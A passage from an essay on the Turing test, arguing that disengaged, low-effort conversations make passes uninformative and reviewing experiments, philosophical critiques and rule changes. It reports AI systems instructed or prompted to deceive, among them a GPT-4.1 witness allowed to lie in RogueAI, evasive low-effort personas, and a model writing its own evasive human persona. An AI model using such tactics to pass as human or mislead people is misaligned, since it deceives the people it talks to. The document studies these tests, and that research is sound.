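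Warwick and Shah recommend having a conversation of some depth rather than asking a list of questions, which seems right. They also recommend questions that draw out emotion and call maths questions a waste of time. This was reasonable advice for judging the chatbots of 2012, which avoided sums, as many people do. It is poor advice for judging language models, since Jones and Bergen's judges learned little from questions about experiences such as being in love.

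Short games leave even less time for follow-up questions. In Jannai and colleagues' online game, *Human or Not?* (2023), each chat lasted two minutes. The judge with the list of questions got through only two of them in her first two minutes with Goostman.

Some judges simply ask the witness whether it is a machine, which tells them little, because both kinds of witness will say no.

An experiment with a related game suggests that such questions may even do harm. For *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) set up a detective game at an Italian science festival. The player could ask each of two copies of the language model GPT-4.1 up to four questions about an invented crime. One copy was told to tell the truth and the other was allowed to lie, and the player then had to shut off the liar. The players knew that both witnesses were machines, so the game tests whether people can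 spot deception, not whether they can spot a machine.

In 415 completed games, players chose correctly 56.6 per cent of the time. In 37 per cent of the games, the player accused at least one witness directly, for example by saying it was lying. These players were right 50.6 per cent of the time, which is about chance, and the others were right 60.2 per cent of the time. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 18, so it is suggestive at best. Candussio and colleagues propose that players who make accusations have already made up their minds, and that an accusation gives the liar a chance to deny it convincingly. Players may also have made accusations because they had run out of ideas, in which case the accusations did not cause the errors.

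Nearly two-thirds of players asked both witnesses much the same questions, which is a sensible way to find differences, but they were no more accurate than the other players. Players who asked about details of the case, such as times and access logs, were right slightly less often than those who did not.

### Evidence in plain sight

The players of RogueAI missed clues in the way the liar replied. The liar asked a question back three times as often as the truthful witness, and it hedged in 30 per cent of its replies, compared with 17 per cent for the truthful witness. Evasion was good evidence in this game because the truthful witness seldom evaded. A simple statistical model that used only the length of the replies, hedges, question marks and ellipses identified the liar in 75.6 per cent of games, but it was trained on hundreds of labelled games, while most players had no practice.

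Judges can overlook much plainer evidence than a hedge. In another of Warwick and Shah's conversations, a judge asked a riddle about black and white, and the program replied that it had no true sense of colour and could see only "the RGB values", the numbers a computer uses to store a colour. It then told a joke that it said was popular in robotic circles. The judge laughed, asked about the chicken crossing the road, and marked the program as definitely human.

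The detector GPTZero outperformed the human judges in Hager and colleagues' benchmark. Two language models also did much better than the judges, even though the models only read the transcripts and the judges had asked the questions.

| Judge | Correct when the machine had no persona | Correct when it had the persona | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who asked the questions | 69% | 40% | 55% |
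| GPT-5.5, reading the transcripts | 93% | 58% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading the transcripts | 96% | 59% | 78% |

When the machine had no persona, the two language models were almost always right, so the judges' questions had drawn out plenty of evidence that the judges missed. A classifier using only the witnesses' word frequencies did no better than chance, so the evidence was not in telltale words. The language models may have had an unfair advantage, because both were released after the models they were judging and may have been trained on those models' writing.

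With the persona, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 fell to less than 60 per cent, while GPTZero did about as well as before. GPTZero relies on statistical patterns, such as how predictable each word is, that a person cannot work out by reading. So the human and AI messages still differed, but mostly in ways a human judge could not use. For her, these games came close to an encoding failure. Reading more carefully would probably have helped her little, and she would have had to ask for something that a witness using the persona could not give in four words.

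Longer conversations of the same kind do not seem to help either. When Hager and colleagues sorted the games by length, accuracy did not rise steadily for any of the judges, and people stayed near chance at most lengths. In RogueAI, players who used all eight questions did no better than average. Both results could mislead, because judges and players could stop as soon as they had decided, so the long games may have been the hard ones. But judges in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games had to stay to the end, and their accuracy did not rise with the number of messages either.

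A sample pair from the benchmark suggests why. The judge asks both witnesses what they do in their free time. One likes hiking and the beach, names a favourite trail, and orders a cheeseburger without tomato at In-N-Out. The other plays *League of Legends* and *Overwatch*, was born in San Diego, and recommends a taco restaurant in Chula Vista. Either witness could be a student or a language model playing one, and ten more questions about food and hobbies would probably not help the judge tell which is which.

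## How the argument differs from the classic critiques, and what defenders of the test reply

Most philosophers who have attacked the Turing test were not thinking of judges who chat about tacos and hiking trails. They imagined a machine that answers difficult questions as well as a person would, and asked whether even that would show that it can think. To get from a conversation to that conclusion, we have to accept four claims:

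1. The conversation contains evidence of what the machine can do.
2. The judge makes good use of this evidence and still cannot tell the machine from a person.
3. The machine can therefore converse as well as a person.
4. A machine that can do this thinks.

The disengagement argument is about whether the conversation contains any evidence. The classic critics mostly assume it does and object to what people conclude from it. Refuting them would therefore not make a test informative if its participants gave each other nothing to judge by.

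### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attacked the idea that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to anything anyone might say. He began by taking the judge out of the definition, because judges may reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style or be fooled by an unintelligent one such as ELIZA. Block thought it silly that whether a machine thinks should depend on how gullible people are. For the sake of argument, he assumed that we can say exactly which replies are sensible.

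Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagined a large team of programmers listing all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might work out what a particular person would say, such as his Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and sends its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

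This machine can reply sensibly to anything a judge might type. But all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers, and Block wrote that the machine itself "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that it also matters how a machine produces its replies. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games may be brilliant, but they are no evidence of how well he plays chess.

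The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimated that an hour's conversation would require about 10^1500 entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites McDermott's later calculation of about 10^22,278 entries for 50 exchanges. Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

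That is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence as the ability to pass. It is much weaker against someone who treats a pass as evidence, since we know before the conversation starts that the machine is not using a list of that size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the machine might still be faking in some other way. Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's diagnosis altogether, arguing that the fault lies in how the machine uses language, not in its inner workings.

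Block also noticed that the list could be much shorter if the machine only had to do as well as ordinary people. In a long test, people get bored, misread sentences, ramble, and complain about having to take it. He suggested that a machine with a fairly small store of conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people. This is very close to the disengagement argument, although Block made the point only in passing.

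Passive judges would shorten the list even more. Suppose judges only type one of 20 lines of small talk, and a conversation lasts four exchanges. A complete list then needs 20 replies to the first message, 400 to the second, 8,000 to the third and 160,000 to the fourth. Someone who wrote one reply a minute would finish in about 70 working weeks. If judges instead chose from the 10^15 meaningful sentences in Block's estimate, the fourth exchange alone would need 10^60 replies. Real judges vary their wording, so the program would also have to recognise that "how's it going" and "how are you" call for the same answer. But Block's machine is impossible to build mainly because judges can ask unexpected questions, so it becomes feasible when they don't.

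### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to send out in response to those that come in, based only on their shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside are sending him stories and questions in Chinese, and he is sending back answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

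Searle was writing about programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Any reader knows that he didn't eat the hamburger, though this is not in the story. Searle argued that he could give the right answer in Chinese by following the rules, and so do everything that a program does, without understanding a word. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that two systems could both pass the Turing test when only one of them understands anything.

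The best-known objection, which Searle called the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle says that anyone who insists a second system in the man's head does understand it is begging the question, because their only reason is that the system gives the right answers.

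The accusation also applies to Searle. He argues that nothing in the man understands Chinese on the evidence that the man, asked in English, would say he doesn't. We would expect him to say this whether or not a second system in his head understood it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Turing test could be a good test even if Searle is right that programs cannot think. If no computer without understanding could pass in practice, a pass would still be a reliable sign of understanding. This defence is harder to use now that language models have beaten people in three-party tests. Someone who agrees with Searle must say either that these tests were too easy or that passing is a poor sign of thought.

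Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room answers questions well. If the room returned only blank slips of paper, nobody outside would think it understood Chinese, and Searle would have no mistaken belief to correct.

### A box of rocks

*Turing Test: 50 Years Later* (Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, 2000) describes a parody of the imitation game that the philosopher Keith Gunderson published in 1964. The judge puts a foot through a hole in a wall, either a man or a woman on the other side steps on it, and the judge has to tell from the way they do it which is the woman. Gunderson then replaced the man with a box that drops a rock when a foot sets off an electric eye. Even if the judge was wrong as often as before, Gunderson saw no reason to say that rocks can imitate. This would show only that someone can rig a box to take a person's place in the game.

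Gunderson objected that a machine might succeed at the imitation game by some means other than thinking, and that the game is only one example of what a thinking being can do. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" but can only show that it sucks up dust.

John Stevenson replied in 1976 that a machine must be able to do many different things to converse well in the game, whereas sucking up dust is a single skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point and mentions memory, simple arithmetic, the rules of games and national politics. Some critics still want a wider range. Harnad, for example, proposes in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991) to test everything that a body with a mind can do.

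Stevenson's reply to Gunderson is the best one, but it is convincing only if the participants engage, as in Turing's sample dialogue, where the witness does a sum and solves a chess problem. When the judge types "how are you" and the witness answers "good u", the judge learns not much more than the very little that can be learned from the foot on the toe in Gunderson's example.

### Questions that only a human could answer like a human

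French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepted that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but objected that only a machine that had lived like a human could pass. He illustrated this with a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there who cannot agree on what flying is decide to certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on their radar screens. Soap bubbles rightly fail, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and probably every other kind of bird.

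According to French, we answer many questions by drawing on unconscious associations built up over a lifetime. A machine that has never fallen off a bicycle or smelled sewage will have different associations. Limiting judges to purely intellectual questions would not solve this problem, because making analogies and categorizing things depend on the same associations. Judges will therefore be able to identify a machine that has not lived a human life, however intelligent it is.

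He suggested asking both witnesses to rate, from 0 to 10, how good "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or a grand piano as a wheelbarrow. Before the test, the judge puts 50 to 100 such questions to a group of people. She then picks the witness whose ratings come closer to the group's average as the human.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that people agree as much as French supposed. At least one contributor thinks "Flugly" is a terrible name for a teddy bear because it sounds like the slang word "fugly". The encyclopedia adds that few judges would think to ask such questions, and that a machine that can learn might pick up the associations as children do.

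French and Labiouse, in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tested PMI-IR, a program that used statistics on how often words occur together. People rated lawyers as most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks, and least like telephones, kangaroos and birds. The program rated them as most like computers, cats and telephones. But PMI-IR was far simpler than a modern language model. Machines can master human language from patterns in its use, which Gonçalves considers a major discovery of recent AI, and this is hard to reconcile with French's pessimism. However, the models that beat people in Jones and Bergen's experiment did not have to answer 50 rating questions, so French's method might still have exposed them.

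French's questions also work only if the witness answers them. He assumed that the machine would play someone from the judge's own culture, so a reply like "I don't speak English" would give it away at once. Eugene Goostman's persona avoided this problem, because a boy from Ukraine could hardly be expected to know what an American company might call a cereal. But a rating is a single number, which even the introverted 19-year-old has no excuse for refusing to type, so judges could get a good deal of evidence from very short replies to these questions.

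### Failing to find a difference

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Hayes and Ford urged their colleagues to give up the test as a goal. To win, they argued, a machine would have to think constantly about the impression it was making, hide any superhuman talents and lie. They called the result "an artificial con artist". One program that won the Loebner Prize sometimes deliberately mistyped a word, then corrected it at human speed. Hayes and Ford compared this to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Copying birds made sense while nobody knew how they flew, but progress came when engineers stopped imitating them and worked on lift, power and stability one at a time.

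This is a strong argument against organising a whole field around the test, but a weaker criticism of Turing. Gonçalves points out that Turing was happy to test machines on chess until Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi raised their objections in 1949. They dismissed chess because it follows fixed rules, and they were the ones who demanded mastery of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that imitating a person can be one long-term goal of AI research without defining the field.

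Hayes and Ford's other main objection is much closer to the disengagement argument. Psychology students learn early not to design an experiment that succeeds by finding nothing, because the experimenter can never be sure she looked hard enough. A machine passes the Turing test when the judge finds no difference between it and a person, either because there was none that mattered or because the judge was not clever enough to ask the right questions. Hayes and Ford illustrated this with the man-woman game. Some research suggested that American women use more colour words than men, such as "crimson" and "scarlet" where a man would say "red". A judge who knows this has a new way to catch the man. Researchers may always discover another such difference, so any pass could later be overturned.

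Playing too few games can cause the same problem. Suppose that judges identify the machine correctly in 14 of 20 games. Judges who guessed by tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time, so by the usual 5 per cent standard the experimenters have found no significant difference, and the machine passes. If the judges are right in 140 of 200 games, their success rate is the same, but they can clearly tell the difference.

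Experimenters can deal with much of this. They can decide in advance how small an advantage for the judges they will ignore, then run enough games to rule out a larger one. They can also check that the judges catch a program known to be incapable, as Jones and Bergen did with ELIZA. The objection also does not apply to every pass, because the judges who picked GPT-4.5 as the human over real people had found a difference and misread it.

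Hayes and Ford also thought that the game could test only for complete success. In their view, a man who seemed unfeminine in 10 per cent of what he said would almost always lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this depends on how many questions he answers. If each message has a 10 per cent chance of exposing him, he gets through 30 messages undetected only 4 per cent of the time, but four messages 66 per cent of the time. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, a witness wrote about four messages in a typical five-minute game.

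Hayes and Ford's doubt remains after even the most searching conversation, because a cleverer judge might always have asked something else. Disengagement, by contrast, affects some conversations much more than others, and the witnesses can cause it. A judge who asks excellent questions will still learn very little if both witnesses answer "idk".

### Why disengagement is a separate problem

Suppose all these critics are mistaken, so that the Chinese Room understands Chinese, nothing could converse well for an hour without thinking, and every judge is clever. If a machine then passes after a conversation that consists of "hi", "hey", "how are you" and "good u", we still don't know whether it thinks, because we haven't found out whether it can converse well for even a minute, let alone an hour.

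Getting participants to engage would not satisfy the other critics either. Even if Searle's Chinese room could keep answering probing questions, he would still say that it understood nothing.

Shieber (2004) explains the logic of the Turing test by comparing it to measurement. To find out whether something is a metre long, we compare it with an object that we take to be a metre long, and if we cannot tell their lengths apart, we conclude that it is a metre long too. French would object that we have chosen too particular an object for the comparison, and Hayes and Ford would ask how closely we looked. But when the participants in a Turing test do not engage, the machine and the human have not been compared at all.

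The disengagement argument also requires no theory of what thinking is. Anyone can read the transcripts and see whether the participants engaged. If they did not, the organisers can change the rules and run the test again.

### Dennett and Moor on searching tests

Daniel Dennett defended the test in a 1985 essay, reprinted as Dennett (2004), *Can Machines Think?*, arguing that a test with properly probing questions is very hard to pass by tricks. This is the best practical answer to Block and Gunderson, because a judge who can raise any subject will soon go beyond any feasible list of prepared replies and will test many abilities besides small talk.

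But Dennett's defence applies only to tests with searching questions. It gives no reason to be impressed by a machine that passes a test without searching questions, which is what the disengagement argument implies. His warning about restricting the judge's questions also applies when a judge who could ask anything sticks to small talk, because she has imposed much the same restriction on herself. Even a searching judge is not enough if the human witnesses dodge hard questions, because a machine can then safely dodge them too.

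In a foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), Dennett described the test as a "conversation-stopper" that the contests had put to an unintended use, though he thought the results would have delighted Turing. The essay *Turing's Brainchild* compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns doubtful judgments into indisputable ones. The comparison suits a demanding test, but after five minutes of small talk, everyone can agree on the result and still disagree about whether the conversation tested anything.

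The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that we should treat a pass as inductive evidence, which supports a conclusion without proving it. Saygin and colleagues report that he thought a pass could be enough to justify believing that a machine thinks, but that later evidence could overturn this belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from Moor in which we discover that a person was operating the machine by remote control.

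Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that we can explain a computer's success by its program, its physical structure and its surroundings, without mentioning thought. Moor replied that such explanations need not compete. We can describe the same machine in terms of its circuits, its program or its thoughts, and the last description may be the easiest to understand. Moor's reply is reasonable when a machine's behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning thought, but that is hardly true of twenty words of slang.

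Moor argued that the test provides good evidence because it lets the judge examine, directly or indirectly, almost every activity that we would count as evidence of thinking, and because it encourages severe testing. The rules do allow such a broad examination, but most judges don't carry one out. The test also failed to encourage severe testing in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, where judges seldom tested knowledge or reasoning.

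Moor's view therefore does not answer the disengagement argument, which is about the strength of inductive evidence. His view does imply that the transcript is further evidence, so an evaluator who became more confident because of the verdict should become less confident again when she reads uninformative replies like "hi" and "not much lol".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes Moor's approach more precise. The strength of a pass depends on how long and deep the questioning is, how skilled the judge and the human witness are, and how many games they play. The encyclopedia uses this to answer Selmer Bringsjord's 1994 objection that an unintelligent machine might pass by luck. Luck becomes negligible over enough long games with skilled participants, but a machine can pass without luck if the participants stay disengaged.

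### Excluding machines built to pass

Gonçalves blames much of the test's bad reputation on Joseph Weizenbaum, who in 1966 called his work with ELIZA a "striking form of Turing's test". Gonçalves says Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn to use language, while Weizenbaum wanted to know how simple a program could be and still fool people. Gonçalves therefore excludes any machine built specifically to pass the test. Admitting such machines, he writes, would be like making a physicist check for sabotage before every experiment.

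His best evidence is a passage near the end of the 1950 paper, where Turing expected a machine that had learned from teaching to show human fallibility naturally, without special "coaching". Other passages count against such a strict rule. The same paper describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to confuse the judge, and in 1952 Turing allowed the machine all sorts of tricks. He evidently disliked a machine whose makers had scripted its behaviour in advance, but he probably would not have disqualified every machine that someone had prepared for the test.

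The rule would exclude MGonz and Eugene Goostman. It is harder to apply to language models, which learn from text but also follow instructions. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt looks like coaching. If it is, the only valid games are those GPT-4.5 played without the persona, and GPT-4.5 lost most of them. Gonçalves does not draw this conclusion, and writes that language models now enable machines to pass the test.

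However strict we make the rule, it restricts only which machines may enter. A machine that meets every condition could still face a judge who asks about the weather and a human rival who doesn't bother to answer. We would then learn very little about the machine from the verdict.

Gonçalves also explains why Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines. Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Someone who has worked out the rules behind a machine's behaviour is less tempted to call it intelligent. Gonçalves infers that Turing expected experts to explain away any success, and that he wanted the test to mark a change in public opinion. This is a good reason not to rely on experts alone, but judges without expertise in computing can still ask difficult questions.

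### Is low effort simply normal?

*Normality and the Turing Test* answers the disengagement argument more directly, although it does not discuss the argument by name. Alexandre Kabbach argues in the paper that the judge compares the machine with ordinary people rather than an ideal of intelligence. Ordinary people misspell words and get sums wrong, so a machine has to make the same kinds of mistakes to be indistinguishable from them. He thinks systems like ChatGPT are unlikely to pass because their makers want them to be exceptionally good, though he allows that someone could train a model to make ordinary mistakes. Jones and Bergen's results fit this view, since GPT-4.5 did far better when it played a teenager who doesn't try hard.

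Someone who reads the test this way could say that there is nothing wrong with a disengaged conversation, just as there is nothing wrong with a witness who can't spell. Many people do answer "not much lol" when a stranger asks about their day. A machine that does the same is behaving normally, which is what the judge was looking for.

This answer is right that such a pass shows the machine behaving like the people in the test, under the conditions the organisers set. But it does not show that the machine would behave like them elsewhere. A bored student may look the same as a program with a dozen canned lines until someone asks for a joke to be explained or for a story about a sister, which the student can usually manage and the program cannot. To find out whether a machine behaves normally across the range of things people do, the judge has to give it the chance to do them.

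Kabbach also answers the objection that judges make mistakes. Turing planned to use many judges, and Kabbach treats their individual errors as noise around an average, as astronomers do when they combine measurements of a star. Errors are part of the test's design, because judges should be wrong half the time if a machine is indistinguishable from people.

Averaging works only when the judges have some evidence and make different mistakes. Suppose 101 judges each question the same two witnesses, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If the witnesses give the judges no useful evidence, each judge has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and so does the majority, however many judges take part. If the judges share a mistaken belief, such as that only people use slang, and each has a 27 per cent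 chance of being right, the majority will almost always be wrong.

Kabbach points out that the game changes how the human witnesses behave. They are competing to seem normal, so they act as they think a normal person should rather than as they usually would. He adds that the judge and the witnesses need to share roughly the same idea of what is normal, which nobody can guarantee when the conversation can be about anything. The organisers therefore cannot treat whatever the witnesses type as the standard of normal behaviour, because it depends partly on the instructions they get and on how much reason they have to try.

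## Rules that make the participants engage

The organisers of a Turing test write the instructions and set everyone's pay, so they have some control over how hard the participants try. They can keep the imitation game and change only its rules.

### A minimum number of messages

Jones and Bergen threw out every three-party game in which the judge had not exchanged at least two messages with each witness. This removed only 7 games from one dataset and 24 from another, leaving more than a thousand. The rule excludes games in which a participant stays silent or leaves immediately.

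A minimum number of messages does not prevent other kinds of disengagement. A judge who types "hi" and "how are you" and gets back "hey" and "good u" has met the minimum. Hager and colleagues required longer dialogues when they reused these games, but a longer dialogue can still consist of small talk. Warwick and Shah objected that a program could get around a ban on silence by sending a full stop, and the same objection applies to any rule that counts messages.

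Discarding short games afterwards can also distort the comparison between two machines if one causes more short games than the other. Organisers can avoid this by having the software block a verdict until the judge has asked the minimum number of questions. They then have no short games to discard, although a bored judge can still type anything to reach the minimum.

Software can also set the pace. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), which reviews recent versions of the test, describes how the two-minute game *Human or Not?* made players take strict turns, limited the length of each message and the time for writing it, and supplied opening lines. These rules kept people playing but made their conversations less rich, since someone writing a short message under a time limit will rarely stop to explain a joke.

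### Two hours with each witness

A program with a dozen stock lines eventually runs out of them, so a longer game should expose it. The most ambitious plan for a long test comes from a bet. Kapor (2002), in *Bet 1*, predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would, with $20,000 going to a charity of the winner's choice.

Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece. A single trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials. Each judge then decides whether each of the four is human or machine and ranks them from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

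The bet is still open, and the rules provide for a final session in 2029. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on the website Metaculus whether a computer would pass under these rules by that deadline. They gave it an 85 per cent chance.

Two hours give a judge plenty of time to probe, but the rules don't make her use it. The human witnesses are supposed to respond in as human a way as possible, and a bored person who shrugs off every question is arguably doing so. If everyone disengages completely, the organisers learn nothing from the 24 hours of interviews. The judges know from the published rules that one of the four witnesses is a computer, so each picks one at random. Each judge then has a three in four chance of taking the computer for a person, and there is an 84 per cent chance that at least two of the three judges do so. If they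 also rank the witnesses at random, the computer meets the second condition at least half the time.

The experiments so far don't show that time alone helps much. When Jones and Bergen tripled the length of their games to fifteen minutes, both language models still passed.

### No time limit and careful briefing

Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and let the judge stop when she had made up her mind. They also briefed the participants unusually carefully. Each participant had to answer a question about their role correctly before starting. Everyone practised on the chat software with a dummy program, and the judges rehearsed the final step of sticking a note marked "human" on one laptop and one marked "computer" on the other. The experimenters still had to exclude eight games because somebody had misunderstood a role.

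All but one of the judges identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. When a man imitated a woman, judges were right in 16 of 37 games, which is statistically no different from guessing.

The games with the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, and the man-woman games lasted 24. Only 4 of the 74 games ended within five minutes, so a five-minute limit would have stopped nearly every judge before she felt ready to decide. Judges were no more accurate in the longer games, perhaps because they took longer when they found the choice hard. For a test that needs a limit, Temtsin and colleagues recommend 24 to 34 minutes, or 14 to 23 if the experimenters compare the machine with chance and skip the man-woman games.

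GPT-4-Turbo won 3 per cent of its games here, while ELIZA, a much weaker program, won 23 per cent in Jones and Bergen's five-minute test. The judges here may well have been more careful, so the strict protocol may not explain the difference.

But the prompt could explain just as much. The model was instructed to answer in formal language, in up to two sentences, to seldom ask a question back, and to make frequent grammatical errors. Few people write like that, and the style is very different from the slang of the introverted 19-year-old. GPT-4-Turbo is also an older model than the ones that passed. The obvious experiment is to run the 19-year-old persona under the protocol of Temtsin and colleagues. If it still won half its games against well-briefed people with no time limit, its earlier success would be much harder to attribute to hurried small talk.

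The protocol takes a lot of resources to run. The 74 games required 185 people, each with their own desk and equipment. An experimenter also had to make sure that they didn't meet beforehand.

### Prizes and a baby elephant

Temtsin and colleagues gave their participants course credit or a NZ$10 voucher whatever the outcome. Rewarding success gives people a reason to try harder. *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes a test of machine speech whose organisers awarded judges points for accuracy and ranked them on a public leaderboard. This should help with lazy judges, but it doesn't give witnesses any reason to make an effort.

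In Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game, the judge personally knows one of two hidden witnesses and has to work out which one is that person and which is an impersonator. All three chat in one room for up to ten minutes. If the judge is right, she and the real person are paid $5 each. If she is wrong, the impersonator gets $10. The real person therefore has a reason to help the judge, as the woman did in Turing's original game.

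The players also had a task to do together, and it took two trial studies to find one that worked. In the first, 29 people in groups of three to five planned a break-in at Area 51, a secret American air base, while hiding their own identities and guessing everyone else's. Sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes and tired the players, some of whom could not relate to Area 51. In the second, 30 people in groups of three worked on simpler emergencies, such as getting a baby elephant that was afraid of heights off a skyscraper roof. These got people talking, and judges reached a decision within ten minutes.

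In the main study, ten groups of three friends played 30 rounds without any AI. The real person sent about 23 messages a round, the judge 22 and the impersonator 20, with an average of seven words each. The real person therefore wrote roughly 160 words a round, compared with the 20 or so that the 19-year-old persona would have written in a typical five-minute game. The study had no version without the prize or the task, so we can't tell how much either contributed to the higher word count. Friends also probably chat more readily than strangers.

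Then Wellyanto and colleagues built an AI system to impersonate the paper's lead author. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and drew on 434,085 messages from his conversations, a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty of his friends played in pairs, without knowing an AI was involved. In one round the AI took his place while a friend impersonated him. In another he played himself and the AI was the impersonator.

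| Witness in the real person's place | Impersonator | Judge picked the first witness | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real person | A friend | 17 of 30 rounds | 39–73% |
| The AI | A friend | 7 of 10 rounds | 40–89% |
| The lead author | The AI | 13 of 20 rounds | 43–82% |

None of these results differs significantly from chance. If judges really did pick the lead author over the AI 65 per cent of the time, the test would need about 85 rounds to have a good chance of showing it. The comparison between the two also had other problems, because both friends had already read the AI's messages in an earlier round and the lead author was answering two chats at once.

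The prize may have led participants to write more. In the rounds with the AI, the friends received $10 regardless of the result, and those who played the impersonator wrote 10 messages on average, half as many as in the first study. However, the AI took about 25 seconds to reply, which would slow any conversation.

The best evidence for the shared task comes from interviews after the games. One participant complained that a witness was trying to sound like the lead author "instead of participating in the actual story". Another had called a witness incompetent and grew suspicious when there was no reply, because the real man would have pushed back. A third found it strange not to get a direct answer to a question. People let such things pass in small talk, but when three people have to get an elephant off a roof, a witness who contributes nothing stands out because the others are contributing.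 The task therefore seems to lower the share of people who disengage, and how much a pass tells us depends mostly on that share.

Set tasks can limit what judges ask, as in the 1991 Loebner contest, which kept judges to one topic. Wellyanto and colleagues also threatened to withhold the prize from anyone who asked personal questions unrelated to the task. This was reasonable because a judge could otherwise identify her friend by asking what she gave him for his birthday. Strangers have no shared memories to ask about, so an ordinary Turing test could start with the task and then let the judge ask anything.

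A more serious weakness is that judges in the first study could not reliably catch even a human impersonator, so we don't know whether they could have caught anyone. A round in which a complete stranger impersonates the friend would show whether they could. If judges failed to catch the stranger, we could learn nothing about the AI from their failure to catch it.

### Three rounds of questions in Finnish

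Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to be easier to tell from a human in Finnish than in English, because its training data contains less Finnish and because everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from formal written Finnish. They ran a three-party test of ChatGPT 5.2 with 36 participants, each of whom judged one game while acting as the human witness in another.

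The judge sent the same question to both witnesses and saw the two answers together. She then said which she thought came from the human, how confident she was on a scale from 1 to 4, and why. She had to complete at least three rounds before giving her final verdict. Games averaged five rounds and lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, with no time limit.

This rule prevents a judge from giving up after "hi", and having to write down a reason may also make her think. Judges were still right about as often as they were wrong. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right and 16 wrong, and Segersven and Henttonen counted the other 3 as undecided because the judges had chosen the lowest confidence rating. Over all 178 rounds, judges were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times.

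The model passed by the standard that Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance, because the judges did no better than chance. But 36 verdicts are too few to rule out that the judges could tell the machine from a human about two-thirds of the time.

Many judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human, and it usually misled them. In the 23 rounds where they cited it, they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked what the witnesses would tell their ten-year-old selves, then chose the answer with a missing comma and the word "mee", a spoken form roughly like "gonna". Segersven and Henttonen blame an outdated idea of what AI can write. This is a readout failure, and more questions won't fix it if the judge marks every answer by the same mistaken rule.

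The three-round rule also produced few real conversations. Judges based their decision mainly on something from earlier in the game, such as a witness's consistency, in only 9 of the 178 rounds. In most of the others, they seem to have treated the question on its own. A rule that sets the number of questions doesn't ensure that anyone follows up on an answer, but the organisers could require at least one follow-up.

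Segersven and Henttonen also described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt itself, which bears on who deserves the credit when a persona succeeds. Its prompt specified a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who answers briefly, forgets details and may "respond evasively". Bergen had doubted that models could work out for themselves what it takes to seem human. This model produced much the same low-effort character that he and Jones had chosen, although its training data may have included accounts of their experiment.

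### When the human sets the length

For every question, the researchers' software added one instruction to the model's prompt, which was to write an answer about as long as the human's.

Matching the length of answers is sensible because judges in Zhao and colleagues' experiment recognised GPT-4 partly by its long answers, and we learn little about a machine's ability if it loses for being wordy. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that matching the length may have made imitation easier, and suggest comparing games with and without this rule.

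They are concerned that the rule removes a clue. It also lets a terse human limit how much the machine reveals. If the person makes no effort and answers "idk", the machine has to answer just as briefly, and the judge learns almost nothing from either of them. A model whose prompt already permits evasive answers can easily write such a reply.

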